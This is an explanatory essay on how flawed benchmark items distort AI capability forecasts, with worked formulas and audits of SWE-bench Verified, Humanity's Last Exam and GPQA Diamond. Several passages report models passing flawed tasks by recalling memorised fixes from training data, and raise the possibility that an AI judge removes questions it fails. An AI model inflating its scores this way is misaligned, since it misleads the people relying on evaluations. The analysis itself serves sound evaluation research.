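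Selecting items that several models all fail picks out sound but hard items as well as flawed ones, because models tend to fail the same hard items. If five models each solved 80% of the sound items independently, the chance that all five would fail a given sound item would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and over 99% of the items that all five failed would be flawed. But Brand and Denain found a much lower share among the 85 problems that none of the five best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in 2025 solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14, or 35%, invalid.

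Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, so errors were several times more common among the unsolved problems. This is only a partial test of the formula, because they extrapolated their overall estimate from the unsolved problems and did not check a random sample of the solved ones. They were also deliberately strict, counting one problem as invalid because its description mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, whose audit covered 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve.

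### The disputed errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) selected questions by model failure from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected questions from specialists and tested each one on leading models before any person reviewed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and that went on to human reviewers.

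If 5% of the attempts had been flawed and all of these had stumped the models, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers would have been flawed, or 27%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 5% is an assumption and some attempts were probably new versions of earlier ones. But it shows how fairly careful contributors could produce a pool with many errors. The reviewers could not be relied on to remove them, because the instructions did not require them to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

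The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the benchmark's biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. FutureHouse found that about 29% of them had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. It released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

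Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, then ran their own review and reported lower rates. Expert disagreement was 15.4% for the whole benchmark and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They also calculate that the 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts have to object. The rest could reflect the different mix of subjects, or FutureHouse's use of published papers as the standard, which may miss results that specialists know from their own work.

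Requiring several experts to object is a better rule for estimating an error rate, since one reviewer can easily miss an obscure but decisive paper. Even so, an error rate of 15.4% is high for a benchmark that forecasters use to assess frontier models. If correct answers to all the flawed questions are marked wrong, those questions make up 17% of the failures of a model that scores 10% and 51% for a model that scores 70%.

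*HLE-Verified*, the corrected version from Alibaba and its Qwen team, provides a better test of the idea that choosing questions that models failed brought in the errors. A sound question could enter HLE only if it was too hard for the models of the time, but a question with a wrong key could enter even if it was easy, so repaired questions should be easier than the others. The table compares the two groups for five models. The first column is calculated here from the published scores, which imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had a change to the question or the key.

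| Model | Questions with no such change | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 8% | 43% |

As predicted, all five models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest, and the gap was largest for the weakest model. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly, compared with 24% of the others. The corrected benchmark includes many questions that the original screen would have rejected as too easy, so it is easier than HLE would have been if its contributors had made no mistakes. Scores on the full set rose by about 8 to 10 points for these models, and the models' ranking did not change.

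The team's repair method may explain part of the gap. *HLE-Verified* had several models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the key. Human experts made the final decisions, but questions where the models' answers differed from the key were more likely to attract attention. This helps find wrong keys, but it could also move some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. The unchanged group also includes questions that the team could not verify, some of which may be impossible to answer.

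Correcting a question can change what it tests, as one repair in *HLE-Verified* may have done. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another decides how much of the draft to accept. It asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs, as a check that the system works. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. *HLE-Verified* changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. The new answer is easier to defend, but an engineer who ran the check might well see a rate just below 1, so the original may have been testing practical experience.

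The number of revised questions also overstates how many errors affected scores, because many of the 1,143 revised questions had faults only in the written explanation of the answer, which graders ignore. A forecaster who used only the 1,811 certified questions and left out the 689 uncertain ones would have cleaner data, but it would cover a narrower range of subjects than the full HLE. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle an answer objectively, and it was more likely to mark questions in the humanities and social sciences as uncertain.

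Phan and colleagues have also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version that changes as people report problems. There are now at least four versions of HLE with different questions or answer keys, so a score is of little use in a trend unless its source identifies the version.

### Expert agreement in GPQA Diamond

Keeping only items that independent experts answer correctly has nearly the opposite effect on errors. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond as those that both expert reviewers answered correctly and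 most non-experts answered incorrectly. The makers also accepted a question if one expert answered it correctly and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

Keeping only the questions on which two experts both choose the keyed answer can greatly reduce the share with a wrong key. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of the questions have a wrong key, and that each expert chooses the keyed answer on 75% of the sound questions and 25% of the wrongly keyed ones, which is the rate for guessing among four options. Experts would then match the key 65% of the time overall, as they did on GPQA. Both experts would match it on 56% of the sound questions and 6% of the wrongly keyed ones, so only 2.7% of the questions kept would have a wrong key.

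The calculation assumes that the two experts make independent mistakes. If a wrong key reflects a common misconception in the field, both experts may share it. If that raised the chance of both experts matching a wrong key from 6% to 30%, about 12% of the surviving questions would have wrong keys.

The requirement that non-experts fail, however, makes wrongly keyed questions more likely to stay in the subset, because a non-expert who finds the right answer to one counts as having failed. The effect is probably small, since non-experts fail most sound questions anyway.

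In the example, the filter also removes 44% of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest. GPQA Diamond excludes sound questions that one of the two experts got wrong, unless that expert made a clear mistake, and it probably misses topics on which specialists disagree. It also excludes questions that most non-experts could answer with a search engine, so it measures difficult but settled knowledge. For experts, the rule selects the easier questions, so the common description of Diamond as the hardest part of GPQA is true only for non-experts.

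The rule also makes the usual human comparison misleading. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* introduces the 198 questions alongside a figure of 65% for experts, but that figure comes from the wider set. The makers chose the Diamond questions largely because the validating experts had answered them correctly, so a model's score of 70% on Diamond does not necessarily mean it has beaten the experts. A fair comparison would need new experts to answer those 198 questions.

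The best models now score close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, failing about seven of the 198 questions in an average run. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a best score of 95.45%, or 189 correct answers, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. If 2.7% of the answer keys were wrong and models always failed those questions, flawed questions would make up 73% of GPT-6 Astra's failures. A one-point difference between two models is about two questions, and either question could have a wrong key.

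These scores limit how many questions can be impossible, but they don't show how many keys are wrong. GPQA has been public for years, so a model may match a wrong key because it has learned it. It may also share the misconception behind the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* partially checks the questions with a response-pattern test, which flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it could analyse. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an option other than the key's.

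That pattern could mean that the key is wrong, but GPQA's writers also designed wrong options to seem plausible to people with partial knowledge of a subject. In one flagged question, models preferred the option to analyse every form of a molecule and prioritise those most likely to be biologically active. Chemists could reasonably disagree about that choice. The study lacked the specialists to settle such cases and treated all the GPQA keys as correct for its main results. The six flags therefore give specialists a short list to check, but they don't measure the error rate.

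### Comparing a subset with a random sample

A subset's scores differ from the full benchmark's partly because the subset is smaller and may contain a different balance of topics. Researchers can measure this effect by scoring the same models on a random subset of equal size. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They used AI judges to find violations of 19 rules that educators follow when writing exam questions, such as having only one correct answer and making the wrong options plausible. They then ran ten models on all the questions, on those without serious writing errors, and on random subsets of the same size, averaging the random-subset scores over 100 draws. The table shows results for the four best models.

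| Model | All questions | Without writing errors | Random, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |

Balepur and colleagues found that removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places in the ranking, and that these changes were larger than random sampling would produce. Removing questions that appeared online, or whose options gave away the answer, did not change the ranking.

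The random splits also raised scores. GPT-5 gained 8.0 points on the questions without writing errors and 3.8 points on the random splits. On average, a model should score about the same on a purely random sample as on the full set, so the random splits probably matched the number of questions that the filter kept from each benchmark. If so, nearly half of GPT-5's gain came from the change in the mix of benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each moved two places after the filter, and the random splits account for one of the two.

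Some of the remaining changes may not come from better questions. Balepur and colleagues chose the best judge for each rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human reviewers about writing errors in AI benchmarks more often than any other model. It rose from third to first on questions it had probably helped to select. A judge may be more likely to flag a question as flawed when its own answer differs from the answer key, which would remove some of its own failures from the benchmark. Repeating the comparison with judges that are not among the tested models would show whether this affects the results.

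Revising questions can also introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with added wrong options written by language models. Average accuracy in the same study fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, while the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that was actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. For a question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key was "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Some of the extra difficulty therefore comes from new errors.

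### A checklist for a subset's documentation

A curated subset's documentation is often enough to estimate how the filter changed the scores. A forecaster should look for the following before adding a subset to a trend.

- The number of items before and after each step, broken down by difficulty and subject. For SWE-bench Verified, these counts reveal that long tasks were about a third as likely to survive as short ones.
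- The rule for removing an item, including how many reviewers had to object and how long they spent on each item.
- Any use of model answers in the selection, and the names of the models. Keeping items that models fail concentrates errors, while removing items on which models disagree with the key tends to raise scores.
- Scores for the same models on the full benchmark, the subset and a random sample with the same size and mix of topics. Scores within each level of difficulty are a useful substitute if there is no random sample.
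- A check of a random sample of the items that remain, including some that models pass.
- The set of items behind any human baseline. A baseline from the full benchmark does not apply to a subset that the makers chose using the same people's answers.
- The items that the evaluator actually ran. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers only 484 of the 500 problems, because the others did not work reliably on its systems, so its scores may differ slightly from those of a developer that runs all 500.

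## Calculating what flawed items do to a trend

Once an audit has estimated how many of a benchmark's items are flawed, a short formula gives the effect on scores. It divides the items into three groups: a share f that fails correct work, a share p that passes anything, and the rest, which are valid. A model passes the valid items at a rate a, its true success rate, which is the number forecasters want. It passes everything in the share p. It also passes items in the share f at some rate m, by guessing what the key or the tests require or by recalling it from training data. The measured score s adds these passes together:

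s = (1 − f − p)a + p + fm

A model that can solve none of the valid tasks has a = 0 and scores p + fm, the benchmark's floor. A perfect solver has a = 1 and scores 1 − f(1 − m), the ceiling. The slope between them is 1 − f − p, so each point of real progress adds less than a point to the score.

For example, if f = 10%, p = 3% and m = 20%, the floor is 5% and the ceiling is 92%. A model with a true success rate of 20% then scores 22.4%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 83.3%. The flaws therefore raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, and in this case the two effects cancel at a true rate of about 38%.

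Sorting items into three groups is a simplification. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* estimated a separate ceiling for each of 19,164 items. The ceiling was above 99.9% for 12,357 items, below 0.1% for 151, and in between for the remaining third or so. The formula accounts for partly broken items through m, an average that can hide large differences between them.

### Apparent slowdowns at high scores

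In the simplest case, f = 10% and there are no false passes or lucky guesses (p = m = 0), so the measured score is 0.9a.

| True success rate | Measured score | True log-odds | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.0% | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 81.0% | 2.20 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 2.94 | 1.77 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 4.60 | 2.10 |

From the top row to the bottom, true log-odds rise by 3.21 but measured log-odds rise by only 1.16. If true log-odds rose by a steady 1.0 a year, this would take a little over three years, and measured growth would slow from about 0.7 a year to less than 0.1. A forecaster who saw only the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

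In this simple case, the measured speed in log-odds is the true speed multiplied by

(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − f)a).

With f = 10%, this factor is 0.91 at a true rate of 50%, 0.53 at 90% and 0.09 at 99%. It equals the share of the model's failures that are genuine, divided by 1 − f, so the apparent slowdown and the build-up of flawed items among a good model's failures are the same effect.

One of GPQA's creators takes a more relaxed view in a post on an NYU site. Experts agreed with the answer key on about 74% of the full set of questions collected for GPQA, after allowing for mistakes they acknowledged making. The post proposes treating 74% as the ceiling and ignoring differences between models above it, so that flawed questions only reduce the benchmark's usable range at the top. This rule is sensible for ranking models if they learn to answer the good questions first, but it is less safe for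 a trend in log-odds. If 26% of questions were impossible, a model that answered 80% of the others correctly would score 59%. Although that is well below the ceiling, the model's measured log-odds would already be rising at only half the true rate.

### Low scores

A constant share of false failures distorts a trend much less when scores are low. If true rates double from 2% to 4%, measured scores double from 1.8% to 3.6%, so a forecaster who tracks doublings still gets the right doubling time. In log-odds, the flaws lower all the early scores by about 0.1. If a benchmark gains 1.0 in log-odds a year, this delays the measured trend by five or six weeks.

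False passes distort a trend most when true scores are low. With p = 2% and no other flaws, true rates of 1%, 2% and 4% appear as 3.0%, 4.0% and 5.9%, so a fourfold improvement looks like a doubling. Forecasters should therefore look first for items that pass bad work when a benchmark is new and very hard, and for items that fail good work when it is nearly saturated.

Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. This corrects for guessing but not for false passes, which have to be estimated separately.

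### Flaws concentrated in hard items

The examples so far assume that easy and hard items are equally likely to be flawed. The SWE-bench review rejected a larger share of long problems than of short ones, which suggests that this assumption is often wrong. The table compares two ways of placing 10 impossible items in a benchmark of 50 easy and 50 hard items. The weak model passes 50% of the valid easy items and 5% of the valid hard ones, while the strong model passes 99% and 90%.

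| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No flawed items | 27.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 flawed, split evenly | 24.8% | 85.1% |
| 10 flawed, all hard | 27.0% | 85.5% |

When all the flawed items are hard, the weak model loses only half a point, because it would have failed nearly all of them anyway, while the strong model loses nine points. The flaws therefore barely affect early scores on such a benchmark, and the later slowdown is sharper than it would be if the flaws were spread evenly.

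The formula still holds, but *a* now describes an easier set of items than the makers intended. Dividing the weak model's score by 0.9 gives 30%, its rate on the 90 valid items. This overstates the 27.5% it would have scored on a flawless benchmark with the intended mix. A forecaster who wants the 27.5% figure needs separate error rates for easy and hard items.

### When models learn to pass flawed items

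The ceiling depends on m as well as f, and m can be high. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several leading models had failed. They removed badly written questions, corrected errors in the answer key, and counted the models' errors before and after these changes. For two sets of school mathematics problems, the counts are enough to estimate every term in the formula except p, which is taken as zero here.

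| | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 300 | 300 |
| Flawed questions | 30 | 27 |
| Average errors per model, original | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Average errors per model, cleaned | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Estimated m | about 52% | about 82% |
| Estimated ceiling | about 95% | about 98% |

On SVAMP, about 14.5 of the average model's 18.8 errors came from the 30 flawed questions, so it passed about half of them. The SVAMP and GSM8K samples had nearly the same share of flawed questions, but the estimated gap between the ceiling and 100% is about three times as large on SVAMP. Many of the GSM8K flaws were presumably ambiguities that models resolved as the question's author did. The search could not find flawed questions that every model passed, so the true values of m may be higher.

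A model can also reach the keyed answer to a flawed item through skill. The NYU post describes a GPQA question on quantum computing that contained a wrong coefficient. A physicist could still identify the keyed answer because it met certain mathematical conditions. An item like this hardly lowers the ceiling for a strong model.

Flawed items distort a trend when m rises from one generation of models to the next. With f = 10% and a constant true rate of 90%, a rise in m from 0 to 50% lifts the score from 81% to 86%. A forecaster who assumed that m was still zero would conclude that the true rate had risen to 95.6%. Models do differ in m by about this much. The reward model that matched 78% of detected mislabels, when its peers matched 38%, would score four points higher than them on a benchmark with 10% flawed items even if it were no better on the valid ones.

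Rising m can also hide a plateau. According to the NYU post, gains above the ceiling come largely from models getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. This can reflect a real skill, like an engineer's ability to work out what a badly written request meant, or it can reflect memorised answers. Only the skill is likely to carry over to new tasks, and the score alone does not show which of the two produced the gains.

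### Choosing a ceiling for the S-curve

A forecaster who fits an S-curve has to set its ceiling. The usual choice is 100%, but an audit may support a lower figure, or the fitting program can estimate one. The effect of this choice is easiest to see when scores have already begun to flatten, as in this invented example. True log-odds rise by exactly 1.0 a year, from a success rate of 50% in year 0 to 95% in year 3. With 10% of the items impossible, the measured scores are 45.0%, 65.8%, 79.3% and 85.7%.

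Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of these scores, which assumes a ceiling of 100%, gives a speed of 0.67 a year. The fitted curve passes 90% about five months after the last score and predicts 96% in year 5, although scores on this benchmark can never exceed 90%. It therefore overestimates future scores, and it also underestimates the speed of real progress. The fit still looks reasonable because it misses the scores by at most 2.4 points, which is close to the random error on a 500-item benchmark.

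With the ceiling fixed at 90%, the forecaster converts each score to ln(s/(0.9 − s)) instead. The fit then recovers the true speed of 1.0 a year and predicts 89% in year 5.

Leaving the ceiling free gives the curve three unknowns: its speed, its midpoint and its ceiling. Three scores x, y and z at equal intervals are enough to determine them, and the ceiling is

L = (y²(x + z) − 2xyz) / (y² − xz).

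The last three scores in the series give the correct ceiling of 90%. Raising or lowering the final score by one point changes the estimate to 93% or 87%, so at this stage the data are useful for estimating the ceiling.

### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

A new benchmark might instead have record scores of 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% in its first four years. The table shows S-curves with three different ceilings fitted to these scores.

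| Assumed ceiling | Speed in log-odds | Fitted scores, years 0 to 3 | Reaches 45% | Reaches 80% | Reaches 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 a year | 2.0, 4.0, 7.9, 15.1 | year 5.1 | year 7.3 | year 8.2 |
| 90% | 0.73 a year | 2.0, 4.0, 8.0, 15.0 | year 5.2 | year 8.1 | year 10.4 |
| 50% | 0.78 a year | 2.0, 4.1, 8.1, 14.8 | year 6.9 | never | never |

Every curve comes within 0.2 points of every score. The sampling error of a 15% score on 500 items is about 1.6 points, so we cannot choose a ceiling from these data. A lower ceiling with a slightly faster climb produces nearly the same early scores as a higher ceiling with a slower one. With ceilings of 90% and 100%, the predicted dates for reaching 45% are close, but the dates for reaching 88% are more than two years apart.

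Estimating the ceiling from the scores does not help, because a one-point change in a single score can halve the ceiling or remove it. For the scores 4%, 8% and 15%, the formula for L gives a ceiling of 64%. If the last score were 14%, the ceiling would be 32%. If it were 16%, the scores would double exactly at each step and there would be no ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from early data. The damping that eventually stops growth is negligible at first, so early data contain information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. The paper also constructs S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even an unlimited number of perfect measurements below that point could not determine the ceiling. Assuming an ordinary logistic curve makes the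 estimate more precise, but that precision comes from the assumption rather than the data.

In their simulated epidemic, the curve fitted to the cases so far kept placing the turning point close to the date of the forecast, until the real turning point came. A forecaster who refits a benchmark trend every few months could make the same mistake and repeatedly announce that progress is about to slow.

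Other work on S-curves reaches similar conclusions. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated growth data that covered only the early and middle stages left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that some forecasters trust no estimate of the final level before the curve reaches its midpoint. Unlike someone forecasting an epidemic, a benchmark forecaster can use an audit to estimate the ceiling before the curve bends.

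### How published forecasts set the ceiling

Many published fits fix the ceiling at 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does so in its one-step method, which predicts a benchmark score directly from a single input. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses curves that run from 0 to 100%, although it notes in a footnote that benchmark errors could keep scores from reaching 100%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) includes an adjustable limit on the error rate, which lets accuracy start above zero but leaves the ceiling at 100%.

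Some recent papers estimate the ceiling by fitting it to the scores. *Universal scaling law* (2026) does this for HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, setting the floor at 25% and plotting accuracy against the scale of training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does it for trends over time, using record scores up to the end of 2025. Its estimates are 94% for MMLU from seven scores, 92% for GPQA Diamond from eight, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from ten.

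The best GPQA Diamond score that Vals AI lists, 95.45%, is already above the estimated ceiling, even though the S-curve had fitted the earlier scores far better than a straight line did. Either the estimate was too low from the start, or newer models have learned to pass some of the flawed questions. The MMLU ceiling is even less certain, because the S-curve was only slightly better than a straight line by the statistical criterion.

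van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get more information out of weak models by giving them hints, such as part of a worked solution. Small models that score near zero on the original benchmark then pass some items, and a single curve with a free ceiling describes scores at every model size and hint level. The gain can be large. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the two smallest models in one family predicted a score close to 100% for the largest on AIME problems, when the true score was 12%. The forecast from hinted scores was off by three points.

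However, the fitted ceiling in that work does not estimate the benchmark's error rate. In one version, a stronger model supplies the hints by influencing each word, and the ceiling reflects how well the stronger model performs. The method also needs correct worked solutions, because a hint from a wrong solution would steer a model towards the wrong key and so raise m.

Epoch AI takes its ceilings from known error rates instead. For its index of model capabilities, it rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. The original version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, so a score of 40% would become 40/57, or about 70%. This is the right correction if models never pass flawed items. If they passed 20% of them, the true rate would be 55%. On SVAMP, where models passed about half, dividing the average score of 93.7% by 0.9 gives an impossible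 104%. The full correction is

a = (s − p − fm) / (1 − f − p),

and it needs an estimate of m for the models in question.

### Bias and sampling noise

The error bars on benchmark scores usually describe sampling noise, the variation that comes from having a limited number of items and runs. If a model has a true rate of 95% but scores 85.5% on 500 items, the standard error of that score is about 1.6 points. With 5,000 items from the same writers and review process, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, but the score would still be 9.5 points too low. Extra runs on the same items would also leave that gap, because they reduce only the variation between runs.

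The saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues uses wider error bars than this, because it treats a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n items, or about 22 for a 500-item benchmark. The bars are still centred on the measured score, as if errors in both directions were equally likely, but flawed items push strong models' scores down.

Comparing two models on the same items removes part of the bias. If both have the same m, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − p, so the ranking is right and the measured gap is slightly too small. If their values of m differ, the worse model can score higher.

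Flawed items also magnify the effect of sampling noise near the ceiling. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a score as a measurement of capability whose error bar depends on where the model sits on the S-curve. On a 500-item benchmark with a 90% ceiling, one standard error either side of a 45% score covers a range of 0.2 in true log-odds. At 85.5%, it covers nearly 0.8. For a series that gains 1.0 a year, the uncertainty in dating a model's ability grows from about ten weeks to about nine months. More items would narrow both ranges, but correctly placing them requires an estimate of f, p and m.

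## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: faulty tests and a false plateau

Forecasters rarely know f, p or m while a benchmark is in use, and two coding benchmarks show how much scores can mislead them. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly for months, and then OpenAI found enough faulty tasks to explain the slowdown. Six weeks later, a new model scored ten points higher than those faults seemed to allow. By then, OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had even more faulty tasks.

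### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit on 23 February 2026. To learn whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

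OpenAI judged that faults in the tests or the description made 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or programmer. About 49 had narrow tests, which require code details that the task never mentions, as in pylint-4551. Another 26 had wide tests, which check for features that the task doesn't ask for. The remaining seven had other faults.

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The original programmer fixed three problems at once, but the task mentions only that the function overlooks zero as a solution when p divides a. Models often fixed this problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

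If models can't pass any of the 82 tasks and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%. The best models' pass rate on the sound tasks would then have risen from 90% to 97% in six months. That is a gain of 1.25 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 for the published scores, so true progress would have been about three and a half times as fast as it looked.

Scores on other tasks also suggest that the plateau was largely false. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score was 23.3% when GPT-5 was the leading model, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53.4% in February 2026. Some of that gain came from better scaffolds, but such a large gain would be unlikely if coding ability had nearly stopped improving.

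Developers ran SWE-bench Verified differently, which makes the size of the rise somewhat uncertain. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, whereas later Anthropic models ran on all of them. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks would score about 71.5% on the full set if it failed all 23 missing tasks. The real effect is probably much smaller. Of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, models had solved 11 in at least one run elsewhere.

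### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. The 10% figure assumes that the 35% error rate among the unsolved tasks they checked also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five leading systems had solved.

Applying the same 35% to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which almost matches Brand and Denain's upper figure. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers rejected a larger share of the hard tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger share, since a 95% interval for Brand and Denain's invalid rate (14 of 40 tasks) runs from 22% to 50%.

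Because six or more engineers read each task, OpenAI was more likely to catch obscure faults, but an engineer was also more likely to object to a task that was merely hard. The second team should have caught many of those mistakes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites its estimate of 5% to 10%.

Both groups looked for faults among tasks that models tended to fail, so neither could estimate how often SWE-bench Verified passes bad code. Brand and Denain warned that some model-written fixes pass the tests but introduce new bugs elsewhere. For this benchmark, p remains unknown, and the 82 flawed tasks are a lower bound on f.

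### Signs of contamination

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, m was about 38% for GPT-5.2, and a similar model could score at most 89.8%. A model that scored 80.9% with 31 passes on flawed tasks would have solved 89% of the sound tasks, leaving it some room to improve. OpenAI therefore already had evidence in February that models could score above 83.6%.

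To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had access to the task's description, the human-written fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

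Some replies leave little doubt that the models had seen the tasks before. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a database problem after seeing a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the fixed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

OpenAI published selected examples and no overall rate, so the probe doesn't show how many points contamination added to any score. A model may also recall a fix when questioned but not use it when working on the task. But OpenAI did find signs that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it, because they had information that the tests required and the description left out.

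### Scores above the ceiling

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published on 7 April 2026, gives a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% two months earlier. Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks in an average trial. Even if all of these were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, it would still have passed 63% of those 82.

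Other models soon did as well or better. R&D World (2026) lists scores from Anthropic's June system card, and Vals AI ran models from several companies on a single scaffold, with results dated 1 September. The table gives two limits for each score, one calculated as if every failure was on one of the 82 flawed tasks and the other as if the model passed all 82.

| Model | Score | Flawed tasks passed, at least | Other 418 tasks passed, at least |
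|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 80.8% | 0% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (R&D World) | 88.6% | 30% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 93.9% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (R&D World) | 95.5% | 73% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Vals AI) | 96.2% | 77% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Vals AI) | 96.4% | 78% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Vals AI) | 97.0% | 82% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so at least 67 of the 82 could be passed. The top scores also exceed the 95% ceiling implied by Epoch AI's lowest error estimate, so they don't show which of the two estimates was more accurate.

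Based on the table, flawed tasks could in principle account for all of Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, it passed 97% of the others, and Mythos Preview may have done no better on those. But if Opus 4.6 passed 31 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 had, it passed only 89% of the others. Mythos Preview passed at least 93% of them, so some of its lead would have to be real.

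### Recall, inference or mistaken flags

OpenAI may have flagged tasks that were unfair but solvable. Its definition covered "extremely difficult" tasks as well as impossible ones, and it chose the flagged tasks from those that o3 did not solve consistently, which could include some that o3 solved occasionally. A better model would pass such tasks more often without having seen the answers.

Better models may also be better at inferring requirements that a task description omits. A careful programmer who opened `nthroot_mod` to fix the missing zero might notice the function's other limitations and fix them too. This useful skill would carry over to new projects. It less convincingly explains success on tasks like pylint-4551, where a model has to choose the same function name as the original programmer and put the function in the right file.

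Models might have passed both kinds of task by recalling solutions from their training data. To test for this, Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor that compared each model's repair with the human one and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the human repair. The auditor looked for signs such as identical comments, with instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looked for long stretches of copied comments. Anthropic removed a task as potentially memorized if either check flagged any attempt by any model, then compared the models on the remaining tasks.

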